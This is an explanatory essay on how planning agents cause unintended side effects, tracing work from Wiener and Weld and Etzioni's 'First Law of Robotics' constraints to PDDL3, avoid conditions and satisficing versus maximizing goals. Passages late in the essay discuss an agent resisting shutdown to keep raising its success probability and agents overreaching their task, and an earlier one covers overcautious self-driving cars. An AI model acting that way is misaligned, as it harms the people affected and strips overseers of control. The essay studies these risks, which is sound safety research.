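For a long time, the same people usually wrote a planning model and its goal together, so the two were what Klassen and colleagues call "in harmony". The goal describes exactly which parts of the modelled state should change, and the model may include only the effects that matter for achieving it. A delivery model written this way includes parcels and places but no vases, so damage to a vase cannot show up in any result, even if a real robot would break one. Standard benchmarks, such as those of the International Planning Competition, also rest on the assumption that state descriptions and goals are complete.

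Real tasks don't come with complete models. In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016) showed that simple ways of turning a solvable real problem into a STRIPS-like model can produce a model with no solution or with solutions that are wrong in the real world. They saw some evidence that these limitations had restricted the practical use of planning, for example in robotics.

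Saisubramanian and colleagues consider incomplete models inevitable, whether people write them or programs generate them from data. They give three reasons why an agent may lack knowledge about its negative side effects:

- Such effects are inherently hard to identify in advance.
- The agent may work in surroundings unlike those in which its developers trained and tested it. Robot vacuum cleaners turned out to catch the hair of people lying on the floor only after they went into use in Asia.
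- People's preferences are hard to write down and vary between individuals and cultures.

A gap in the model can also make an agent too cautious. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls standing in the street. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the cars' model left out the fact that edging forward could startle the birds, and the developers later added it.

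The model can also leave out facts about the present situation. Suppose the parcel model has a fluent vase-in-path, and going straight across breaks the vase if vase-in-path is true. If nobody lists vase-in-path in the initial state, the planner treats it as false under the closed-world assumption. It then predicts no damage, even though its description of the action is correct.

The designers of the Internet Softbot, a program that planned with Unix commands and internet services, gave up the closed-world assumption for this kind of reason. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). Even if the softbot's database contains only one Mitchell at CMU, it cannot conclude that there are no others, so it runs a command that lists all of them and, if necessary, asks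 the user which one to choose. It also records that this list is complete, so it can again treat a missing entry as false, but only for this list. When a search would take too many resources, it asks the user for more details first.

The robot could handle vase-in-path the same way, by treating the fluent as unknown and looking. But this approach does not help with effects that a description omits. The softbot still relied on a logical model of what each command does, and its designers had to write one for every new service.

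### Six reasons why people leave things out of goals

When a program learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may have little idea of what the model contains. Klassen and colleagues list six situations that could lead people to specify too little, and argue that learned models make several of them more likely:

1. The model is accurate, but the person doesn't realize that the side effect can happen. Building the model by hand might have forced them to think about it.
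2. The person doesn't fully understand what a fluent refers to, for example how small an object has to be to count as "small".
3. The person doesn't know all the fluents in the model and so cannot express their complete goal.
4. The model has no fluent for the side effect, so the person cannot directly exclude it even if they foresee it.
5. The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on that. A plan might cause it even if the person had excluded it in the goal, as with the incomplete delete list in the parcel example.
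6. The person expects the system to fill the gaps with common sense and social norms, as another human would.

Klassen and colleagues expect more people to rely on common sense in this way if planners become more widely used, or if programs generate goals from instructions in ordinary language. Their position paper argues that these risks exist but does not measure how often they occur.

Klassen and colleagues also see an advantage in learned models. A general-purpose model may include fluents for vases and many other things the user never mentions, and a planner could use these fluents to recognize and avoid side effects. They call for more work on the learning methods this requires, which must record more effects than any one goal needs.

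### Planning models written by language models

Language models have since become another source of planning models. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this work, describes a robot planner that queries a language model when planning fails and adds the missing preconditions and effects to its action descriptions. This is a sensible way to repair gaps that block a plan, but an unmodelled effect on a vase would never trigger the repair because it doesn't make planning fail.

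Language models can overlook indirect effects. Wu and Liu tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on questions about the results of actions. In one typical error, a block is moved from the top of another block to the table, and the language model misses that the lower block now has nothing on it. On the questions about indirect effects in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), GPT-4o scored 0% and o1-preview scored 18.4%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

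Checking a generated planning model is a more lasting difficulty. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) had language models write planning models from descriptions in ordinary language, and compared the results with hand-built reference models. Their score averages the share of the reference model's plans that work in the generated model and the share of the generated model's plans that work in the reference model. Across eight domains, gpt-5-mini averaged 54% without feedback and up to 72% with it. With its errors pointed out and a search over possible corrections, it reached 100% at least once in every domain.

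A score of 100% does not guarantee that the generated model includes every effect. Take the complete parcel model as the reference, and suppose that a language model leaves vase-intact off the delete list of go-straight-across. If the test goal is parcel-in-office, both models have the same two plans, and the score is

½ (2/2 + 2/2) = 100%.

If the test goal also includes vase-intact, the reference model has only the corridor plan. The generated model has two plans, one of which fails in the reference, so the score is

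½ (1/1 + 1/2) = 75%.

The score therefore detects the omission only if a test goal or a precondition depends on the vase. The feedback that Oswald and colleagues gave the language models has the same limitation, because it also comes from comparing plans. A stronger language model might omit fewer effects, but this test would still miss any omitted effect that no plan depends on.

Even omissions that do affect plans can go unnoticed at first. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined 27 errors from failed household tasks for which o3-mini had written the planning models. Most were mistakes in describing the particular problem. Others were missing or wrong preconditions and effects in the action descriptions, and many of these caused no trouble at first but could do so later in execution. Having another language model review the planning models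 was unreliable at the time. In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a language model that checked planning models for errors of meaning was right 55% of the time, close to chance.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a measure of danger to the classical planning model. Designers mark certain actions as dangerous under stated conditions, and each time a plan takes a marked action under those conditions, a danger counter changes by a set amount. A plan counts as safe if it achieves the goal and the counter doesn't end above a threshold. In the parcel example, going straight across while the vase is intact could add 1 to the counter. A threshold of 0 would then rule out that route even if the goal didn't mention the vase. But unmarked actions never change the counter, so if the designers hadn't thought of the vase, the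 three-action plan would count as safe.

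## When did planning researchers begin to treat side effects as a danger, and what did they propose?

Warnings about machines that do exactly what someone asks are older than STRIPS. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave one in a lecture in December 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards his son dies in the machinery at the factory where he works, and the company sends the father £200 as consolation.

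Wiener also warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making a huge stock of bottles that nobody would buy. A machine that learned strategy from a war game could win on points and sacrifice everything the country cared about, if the game's rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted. Wiener saw a danger when people communicate their purpose to a machine incompletely and the machine acts too fast for them to step in. He wrote that we had better be sure in that situation that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", but he didn't suggest a method for making sure.

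### Planners that protected their own plans

Planners of the 1970s had safeguards only against damage to their own plans. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER, for example, had a mechanism called protection, which recorded the goals the program had already achieved and checked for actions that would undo them (Tate, 1975).

Suppose that block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. HACKER moves C to the table and puts A on B, but it cannot then move B without taking A off, which violates the protection. It therefore tries the reverse order and puts B on C first. Now A is at the bottom of the pile, and HACKER has to take B off C to reach it. After this second violation, HACKER allows the protection to be broken and ends up with the same result as STRIPS. Richard Waldinger's planner of the same decade handled such cases better by fitting the steps for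 one goal into an earlier point in the plan for the other. The solution here is to move C to the table, put B on C and then put A on B.

In the parcel example, a planner of this kind would protect parcel-held from when the robot picks up the parcel until it puts the parcel down. It would not protect vase-intact, because the robot didn't have to make that fact true and no later step depends on it.

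### Concerns in the UNIX Consultant

Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted planners to consider more than the goal they are given. Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, described PANDORA, a planner then under construction. It simulates each plan in a hypothetical world and checks it for anything undesirable. If the plan would get the planner killed, PANDORA can adopt a new goal of preventing this and revise the plan. When two goals conflict, it tries to resolve the conflict and, if that fails, gives up the less valuable goal. An effect could therefore count against a plan even if the original goal didn't mention it. But the unmentioned goals in these examples, such as avoiding hunger and staying alive, are the planner's own.

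A later system from the same group was designed to protect its user's goals. Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, in *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (1988), describe UC, a program that answers questions in ordinary English about the UNIX operating system. When a user asks how to free up disk space, UC's planner, KIP, can find only one plan, the command rm, which deletes files. UC recommends rm but warns that the user will not be able to recover a deleted file. This warning would be out of place if the user had asked how to delete a file, so KIP considers whether the user intended the effect.

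KIP finds such problems using concerns, which are stored records of the ways a particular plan is likely to go wrong. Some are about conditions the plan needs, such as paper in the printer. Others, called goal conflict concerns, are about effects that would damage something else the user wants.

Marc Luria, who developed KIP, gave several examples. In one from Luria's *Expressing Concern* (1987), a user wants to move a file named paul to the file named mary. The command "mv paul mary" does this, but if a file named mary already exists, the command destroys its contents. The user hasn't asked for those contents to be kept. Under Luria's general procedure, KIP handles the request as follows:

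1. KIP retrieves the stored plan and its concerns. One concern links the plan's destructive effect to an interest, which is a general state of affairs that KIP assumes the user cares about. Here the interest is preserving the contents of one's files.
2. From this interest, KIP can infer a specific goal that the user never stated, which is to preserve the contents of mary.
3. KIP considers the degree of the concern, a number from one to ten. It depends on how likely the effect is, how likely the user is to hold the threatened goal, and how important that goal would be. KIP disregards a concern of low degree. If the degree is high, it changes the plan or looks for another. In between, it can keep the plan and pass the concern on to the user.
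4. UC tells the user to type the command and adds that "if the file mary exists, it will be deleted".

Luria pointed out that NOAH, Earl Sacerdoti's planner of the 1970s, could not detect conflicts of this kind. NOAH compared the steps of a plan only with one another, and detected a conflict only when one step destroyed a precondition of another. Comparing the steps with every goal a user might have as well would take too much computation. Human advisers, by contrast, consider only a few possible problems. In Luria's example, a mother who tells her child that his shoe is in the basement may also tell him to turn off the light there, but not to close the basement door.

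KIP could be this selective because Luria had chosen the concerns and entered them by hand, drawing on his own experience of UNIX and on conversations with other users in his research group. UC's knowledge of concerns was "fragmentary", according to Wilensky and colleagues, so it could fail to give a warning just because nobody had entered the relevant concern. UC also could not run UNIX commands itself, so a person read every plan before any commands ran.

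UC refused some requests altogether. When a user asked how to crash the system, UC detected a conflict between helping the user and protecting the system, gave priority to protecting the system, and apologized, saying it could not answer.

### The First Law of Robotics

The Internet Softbot, which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni were developing at the University of Washington in the early 1990s, did run commands. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, argued that researchers needed credible ways to prevent harm before they released autonomous agents into the real world. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, in which a robot's duty not to injure people outranks its duty to obey them. Weld and Etzioni illustrated the danger with two cases:

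- A construction robot receives an order to fill a pothole. It does so, but abandons its steamroller on a busy highway, along with lumps of tar and spilled oil.
- A softbot, or software robot, has to bring disk utilization under 90%. It does this by deleting LaTeX files (typeset documents) that nobody can replace, without first copying them to tape.

Both agents do what they were told. Weld and Etzioni concluded that some ways of carrying out an order are worse than others, and that sometimes it is better not to carry it out at all.

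Weld and Etzioni considered several remedies before choosing their own. A utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world, can express more than the constraints they chose, but it turns planning into optimization, so the agent may have to examine every plan to find the best instead of stopping at one that works. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would also take too much computation. Engineers could design safe reactions into an agent that doesn't plan, but they would have to repeat the work for each goal and for each user with a different notion of harm. Weld and Etzioni therefore kept the classical planner, which accepts any plan that works, and added two kinds of constraint, called dont-disturb and restore. They credited Wilensky and Luria with a forerunner of dont-disturb.

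### What dont-disturb forbids

The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids the agent to make the condition C false. Let W₀ be a logical description of the world at the start, and let Wⱼ be the description after the j-th of n actions. C can contain variables, such as f for a file, and a substitution θ replaces them with particular objects. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

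if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the condition on the right. In words, every instance of C that is true at the start must also be true after each action. The constraint for the softbot is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The condition is that f is on tape or f is a file, so the softbot may delete a file only if it has a backup on tape.

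The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids new violations of C but doesn't require C to hold. Suppose C states that all of Gore's files are read-protected, but one of them, .plan, is readable at the start. If C had to hold throughout, the agent would be in violation before it did anything. Under dont-disturb(C), the agent must not make any more of Gore's files readable, but it doesn't have to protect .plan.

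This choice also ensures that any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. For example, dont-disturb(door-open) and dont-disturb(door-shut) together require the agent to leave the door as it is. If constraints instead required conditions to hold, one could require the door to be open and another require it to be shut, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such constraints is consistent. Even with dont-disturb constraints, there may be no plan that satisfies them and also achieves the goal.

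Weld and Etzioni allow dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they interpret as an order not to change whether P is true of anything. This interpretation treats P(x) and ¬P(x) as separate constraints. If the formula were read as one condition, it would require nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Under Weld and Etzioni's interpretation, imposing this constraint on every fluent would forbid all change, including the change the user asked for.

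### The violation test and the four repairs

Planners of the early 1990s already checked whether a new action would undo something that the rest of the plan needed. Weld and Etzioni extended this check to facts that the user wants to protect. Before the planner adds an action, it compares each effect E of the action with each constraint C and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which E would make C false. For example,

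violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) = ¬Q,

because making P false breaks the constraint only if Q is false too. A result of "true" means that the effect always breaks the constraint, and "false" means that it never does.

The test takes O(ec) time for an action with e effects and a constraint with c literals (facts or negated facts), so the time grows at most in proportion to e × c. Checking an action with 10 effects against 20 constraints of two literals each takes roughly 400 comparisons, regardless of how many states the world could be in.

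If the result is anything other than "false", the planner has four possible repairs:

1. It can *disavow* the threat if E was already true in the initial state. For example, a softbot may delete a temporary file that it created itself, because the file didn't exist at the start.
2. It can *confront* the threat if the effect occurs only under some condition S. The planner then adds a subgoal that S be false when the agent acts. An agent that wipes a counter, for instance, can keep the floor clean by catching the crumbs as they fall.
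3. It can *evade* the threat by ensuring that violation(E, C) is not true after the action. The planner works out what has to hold beforehand and adds that as a subgoal.
4. Otherwise it must *refuse* to add the action and look for another way to achieve its subgoal.

Suppose the softbot has to reduce disk utilization and its planner considers the action "rm paper.tex". The action's effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the test returns

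¬written.to.tape(paper.tex).

Deleting the file would therefore break the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists at the start. It cannot confront the effect either, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. It evades the threat by adding the subgoal written.to.tape(paper.tex), and the resulting plan copies the file to tape and then deletes it. If the softbot cannot back up the file, the planner has to refuse the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is none, the softbot should refuse the user's request.

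The test itself takes little computation. Refusing actions that violate the constraints may speed up planning because it leaves fewer options to explore, but it may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or even to search forever.

### Cleaning up with restore

Some temporary changes are harmless, and dont-disturb would be too strict for them. To read a compressed file, an agent has to uncompress it, but it can compress it again afterwards. The constraint restore(C) applies only to the end of the plan. For a plan of n actions with goal G, it requires that, for every θ,

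if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Under restore(C), every instance of C that is true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. With restore(compressed(f)), the agent has to recompress any file it uncompressed while working, but not one that the user asked it to leave uncompressed. The pothole robot also needs this kind of constraint, because it has to bring its steamroller onto the road to do the job.

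Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal and restore below it, so the agent refuses an order it cannot carry out safely, but carries out an order even if it cannot clean up afterwards.

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first ignores them and finds a plan that achieves the goal and satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. It then uses the violation test to find what the plan disturbs, and adds a cleanup goal for each disturbance. If it cannot achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that one and tries the next. Cleanup actions can cause new disturbances, so the planner checks them too.

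This method can miss a tidy plan, because the planner doesn't reconsider the choices it made in the first phase. Weld and Etzioni reported that the problem hadn't arisen in the cases they investigated. They explained that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse, and conjectured that cleanup goals seldom interfere with one another.

The choice of constraint matters in the parcel example because breaking the vase is not easy to reverse. With dont-disturb(vase-intact), the violation test returns "true" for go-straight-across, so the planner must reject that action and use the corridor. If the corridor were closed, the robot would not deliver the parcel. With restore(vase-intact), the planner may choose go-straight-across in the first phase. If it does, it later abandons the cleanup goal because no action mends the vase, and it returns the plan that breaks the vase, even though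 the corridor plan would have satisfied both the goal and the constraint.

### Limits that Weld and Etzioni admitted

Weld and Etzioni wrote that their work raised more questions than it answered, and they didn't claim to have found the right way to formalize harm. One question concerned resources that a task has to use up. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but neither of their constraints limits how many. They suggested a further constraint, min-consume, which would make the agent use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan, which they had set out to avoid.

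Asimov's First Law also forbids harm through inaction. To address this, Weld and Etzioni considered adding an argument to each constraint to say whose behaviour it covers. With "self", the agent would watch only its own actions, while with "Sam" or "everyone" it would also clean up after other people and try to stop them from doing damage. They pointed out that the agent wouldn't know what other people were trying to do, so it might undo changes that they wanted, or tidy up while they were still working. Users would probably find this extremely annoying. The agent might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

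The method also assumes, as classical planning usually does, that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action's description lists all its effects. If a description omits an effect that violates a constraint, the violation test cannot detect the violation. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important open question was how to remove the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

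### Constraints in PDDL3

About a decade later, constraints on a whole plan became part of PDDL, the standard planning language. The page of the fifth International Planning Competition lists them among the main new features of PDDL3, the version for that competition. Gerevini and Long (2005) explain in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* that the organizers wanted to put more emphasis on plan quality. Safety was a smaller part of their case, though one of their examples is a fragile block that must never have anything on top of it.

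In earlier versions of PDDL, a plan's goal test covered only the final state. PDDL3 tests the whole sequence of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ. For a condition φ,

(always φ) holds if Sᵢ ⊨ φ for every i from 0 to n.

Other operators require φ to hold at some point, before a deadline, or during a set period. A designer can put constraints in the file that describes the actions, so that they apply to every task in that domain. Gerevini and Long recommend this for safety conditions, such as legal requirements and operating procedures, that every plan must respect even though breaking them is physically possible. If the designer had added (always vase-intact), a user who wrote only parcel-in-office as the goal would still get the corridor plan.

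PDDL3 also has preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate for a penalty. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, give an example with three preferences, whose penalties are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the preferences with penalties 10 and 1 scores 11, and a plan that violates those with penalties 5 and 1 scores 6. The planner minimizes the score, so the second plan is better.

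Preferences allow trade-offs, which Weld and Etzioni had left as an open question. In the parcel example, where each action has a cost of 1, an optimal planner protects the vase only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 1, because the corridor route takes one extra action.

The constraints differ in what they require when a condition is false at the start or the goal cannot be achieved without violating it.

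| Constraint | When C must hold | If C is false at the start | If every plan for the goal violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb(C) | After every action | Nothing is required | The agent refuses the goal |
| restore(C) | At the end | Nothing is required | The agent achieves the goal anyway |
| (always C) | In every state, including the first | No plan is valid | No plan is valid |
| Preference for (always C) | In every state, including the first | Every plan pays the penalty | Every plan pays the penalty |

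### Maintenance goals

The constraint (always vase-intact) expresses a maintenance goal, which requires a condition to stay true throughout. The goal parcel-in-office is an achievement goal, which is finished once the parcel is there. If the vase starts intact and only the robot can change the world, the maintenance goal and dont-disturb(vase-intact) allow the same plans.

A dont-disturb constraint and a maintenance goal can differ when other people are present. Suppose a child is playing near the vase. The constraint dont-disturb(vase-intact) applies only to what the robot does, so the robot can comply by keeping away. A maintenance goal fails if anyone breaks the vase, so a robot with that goal might lock the vase in a cupboard or keep the child out of the room, and both of these are themselves side effects. Weld and Etzioni foresaw this difficulty for agents that try to prevent other people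 from causing damage.

### Planning with avoid conditions

In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to plan efficiently when a plan must avoid certain states, such as dangerous ones. An avoid condition φ is a formula that must be false in every state of the plan, including the first, so it means the same as (always ¬φ). In the parcel example, φ would be ¬vase-intact.

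A simple method adds ¬φ to the goal and to the preconditions of every action, so that an ordinary planner cannot continue once φ is true. But if φ is complicated, the rewritten task can become very large. Another method, called pruning, leaves the task unchanged and discards any state the search reaches where φ is true.

Steinmetz and colleagues added ways to predict that φ will become unavoidable. Suppose φ is y, and the goal z requires x, which in turn requires y. All three are false at the start, but every plan will have to make φ true. The planner can recognize this by finding a trap, a set of states from which no plan reaches the goal without making φ true, and can then discard those states early.

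The tests used adapted versions of standard planning benchmarks. In some, φ ruled out certain combinations of roads. Each attempt had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. In the results below, any valid plan counted as a solution.

| Method | Solved, out of 573 solvable tasks | Proved unsolvable, out of 290 unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ¬φ to preconditions and goal | 43 | 37 |
| Pruning | 271 | 83 |
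| Pruning with the best prediction method | 279 | 139 |

Prediction made little difference to how many solvable tasks the planner solved, but it helped considerably in proving that no acceptable plan exists. An agent that ranks safety above its orders needs such proofs to know when to refuse an order rather than keep searching. Even the best method found a proof for only 48% of the unsolvable tasks.

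### Who decides what to protect

In all this work, someone has to specify what to protect. Luria entered KIP's concerns by hand, and Steinmetz and colleagues designed most of their benchmarks assuming that a human modeler writes the avoid condition. In 2022, Klassen and colleagues still described negative side effects from underspecified goals as a "less well studied" risk than plans that fail because the model is wrong.

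With a variable, the softbot's single constraint covers every file that exists when it receives an order, so nobody has to list the files one by one. But a person still has to think of protecting files and describe the harm correctly. If f stands for a file's name, as in the paper.tex example, the constraint protects the existence of a file with that name and not its contents. The softbot could free disk space by copying an empty file over paper.tex. A file with that name would still exist, so the test would detect no violation, but the document would be gone. The user could prevent this by adding a constraint about contents, but would have to think of it first.

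## Is a goal that can be finished safer than one to be maximized?

Constraints such as dont-disturb protect only what someone has thought to list. The form of the goal might offer a broader safeguard. The parcel planner's achievement goal is finished once the parcel is in the office, but an agent that maximizes a score, such as the number of parcels delivered, is never finished because it can always try for a higher score.

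An agent with an achievement goal stops when the goal holds, and anyone can check the result by looking at a few facts. The agent gains nothing by delivering a second parcel or standing guard over the first. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, add that goals focus the search and let a planner recognize success without comparing the state it has reached with every alternative. They relate this to Herbert Simon's 1955 theory of satisficing, in which a decision-maker sets a satisfactory level and accepts an option that reaches it instead of looking for the best.

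### Three ways to solve the parcel problem

Whether this protects the vase depends on how the solver chooses among the plans that reach the goal. In the parcel example, two plans reach it, a shorter one that goes through the vase and a longer one that takes the corridor.

For a solver that returns any valid plan, a plan that breaks the vase is as acceptable as one that spares it. If the solver picks one of these two plans at random, the vase breaks half the time.

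A solver that returns the cheapest plan always goes straight across, because the damage costs nothing.

Suppose that actions can fail and that the solver maximizes the probability of success. Going straight across delivers the parcel 99% of the time, and the corridor route 98%. The solver goes straight across, breaking the vase for one extra delivery in a hundred. If the two figures were swapped, it would use the corridor, but only because that route happened to be more reliable.

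All three solvers have the same finishable goal, but the any-plan solver does damage by chance, while the other two do it when damage helps them optimize. Suppose that a task has 100 valid plans, and that only the one requiring the least effort breaks a vase. The any-plan solver, choosing at random, breaks it 1% of the time, while the least-effort solver breaks it every time. If instead the least-effort plan is harmless and the other 99 break the vase, the any-plan solver breaks it 99% of the time and the least-effort solver never does. Optimizing is therefore dangerous whenever damage saves a little effort or adds a little certainty, but it can also be safer than choosing at random.

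| Solver | Route in the parcel example | Smallest change that protects the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid plan | Either | Add vase-intact to the goal |
| Cheapest plan | Straight across | Charge more than 1 for breaking the vase |
| Highest probability of success | Straight across | Value the vase at more than 0.01 of a delivery |

If a delivery is worth 1 and an intact vase is worth w, the corridor route has an expected value of 0.98 + w and the direct route 0.99, so a maximizer takes the corridor when w is greater than 0.01. A maximizer that values the vase at just over 0.01 is therefore safer for the vase than an any-plan solver that gives it no value.

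### Can an agent ever be sure it has finished?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a goal that can be finished may not limit how much an agent does. Suppose an agent has to make at least one million paperclips and always chooses the action that makes success most probable. After making the millionth paperclip, it still can't be certain that it has a million, because it may have miscounted. Making more slightly reduces the chance of failure, and the goal includes no penalty for using materials. Asking for exactly one million doesn't help, because the agent can keep recounting them to become more certain.

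The parcel example can show the arithmetic. Suppose that the parcel holds a document, that any copy will do, and that each delivery independently succeeds 99% of the time. After k deliveries, the probability that at least one copy has arrived is

1 − 0.01ᵏ.

The probability of success is 0.99 with one delivery, 0.9999 with two and 0.999999 with three. It never reaches 1, so an agent that maximizes only this probability can always raise it by sending another copy.

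Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). He borrowed a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. Soares replaces the broom with a robot that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and that maximizes its expected score. The score leaves out the flood and everything else Mickey would mind. Even if the score included these things, the robot could keep adding water to make it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it is less likely to fill the cauldron if it is off.

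These arguments apply to agents that maximize a probability. A classical planner assumes that its model is correct and its actions never fail, so once the goal test succeeds it has no remaining doubt to reduce. Designers can also give an uncertain agent a stopping rule. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (hence BDI) that differ in when they drop an intention:

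- A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it still has the goal.

Belief in this logic is a matter of yes or no, so an agent that believes it has a million paperclips can stop counting.

A numerical threshold has a similar effect. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success may use either route in the parcel example and, like the any-plan solver, is indifferent between them. If the threshold is 98.5%, only the route through the vase is acceptable. Bostrom also considered agents of this kind and pointed out that they won't necessarily choose a modest plan, since the first acceptable plan they find could be the one a maximizer would choose.

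A penalty on effort limits the number of deliveries. If success scores 1 and each delivery subtracts 0.001, the agent sends a second copy because it adds 0.0099 to the probability of success. A third would add only 0.000099, so the agent stops at two. But penalizing effort also makes the least-effort solver go through the vase. Researchers later proposed a different penalty for agents trained on rewards, based on how much the agent changes the world.

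The computer scientist Stuart Russell described another effect of optimization in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014). If a system optimizes a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution very undesirable. Suppose that the parcel robot has to minimize its delivery time, and that driving faster makes more noise. The robot drives at top speed, however loud that is, because noise isn't part of its objective. The light doesn't affect delivery time, so the robot has no reason to touch the switch. The variables at risk are those whose extreme values allow a better score. An any-plan solver might also choose top speed, but its goal gives it no reason to prefer that speed to a slower one that still gets the parcel delivered.

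### Objections to the picture of a maximizer

Some critics reply that nobody would put such a literal-minded system in charge of anything important. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that AI systems have to behave acceptably in minor tasks before people trust them with major ones.

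Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to a different assumption, that an AI model must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much more psychologically complex, with humanlike motives and personas that they acquire from their training text. He still thought it plausible that such models could become dangerous in other ways.

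Both replies weaken the argument from pressure to optimize. They do less to weaken the argument from indifference, because a solver that accepts any plan maximizes nothing and can still break the vase. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply also relies on someone noticing the damage. An owner would notice a theft or a traffic accident, but might not notice a deleted file until long after coming to trust the robot or program. An optimal planner is a maximizer, whatever is true of systems that learn from text, because its designers built it to find the plan with the lowest total cost.

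### What a goal means when all else is not equal

In 1991, Wellman and Doyle asked what a goal implies about an agent's preferences. They rejected the simplest answer, that every outcome in which the goal holds is better than every outcome in which it doesn't. Their example was a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may wait a long time for them, get poor ones, or slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. But if the goal were the only standard, nothing the monkey did to get bananas would count as irrational.

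Doyle, Shoham and Wellman proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* (1991) that this absolute reading also rules out trade-offs. An agent with several independent goals can distinguish only three grades of outcome: those that satisfy all of the goals, some of them or none. An outcome that satisfies nine goals out of ten ranks the same as one that satisfies a single goal.

Wellman and Doyle's alternative is that a goal is something the agent prefers to its opposite, all else being equal. They divide the description of an outcome into whether a proposition γ holds and everything else, which we can call β. Then γ is a goal if

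(γ, β) ≿ (¬γ, β)

for every β that is possible both with γ and without it. The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as". If the left side is strictly better for at least one β, then γ is a strict goal. Two outcomes with different values of β fall outside the definition, so the goal alone doesn't rank them.

In the parcel example, the vase is part of β. Suppose that outcomes differ only in whether the parcel is in the office and whether the vase is intact, and that the agent is never indifferent between two outcomes. It could rank the four outcomes in 24 ways. If parcel-in-office is a goal, the agent must prefer delivery to non-delivery whenever the vase is in the same state in both outcomes. Six rankings satisfy this condition, and three of them place delivery with a broken vase above delivery with an intact one.

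Adding vase-intact as a second goal leaves two possible rankings of the outcomes. Both put delivering the parcel with the vase intact first and failing at both goals last. They differ on whether it is better to deliver the parcel and break the vase or to leave the parcel undelivered and the vase intact. This matters if the corridor is closed and the agent can't achieve both goals. Listing more goals cannot settle the question, because someone still has to decide how much each is worth. Weld and Etzioni settled it by ranking each constraint above or below the delivery goal, so the agent refuses the delivery under dont-disturb and makes it under restore.

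The ranking of plans is just as incomplete. When outcomes are certain, Wellman and Doyle can rank one plan at least as high as another only if it achieves every goal the other achieves and their outcomes are otherwise the same. With parcel-in-office as the only goal, the three-action plan is neither better nor worse than the corridor plan. It isn't better than doing nothing either, because doing nothing leaves the vase intact. An agent can achieve its goal and end up worse off, since the steps it takes may change other things it cares about.

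What counts as a goal can also depend on how someone describes the outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" are separate facts, neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal. But if the facts are chosen so that only outcomes in the rain can be compared, wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. One remedy is to state the more basic goal of staying dry. Another is to make the goal conditional on being out in the rain.

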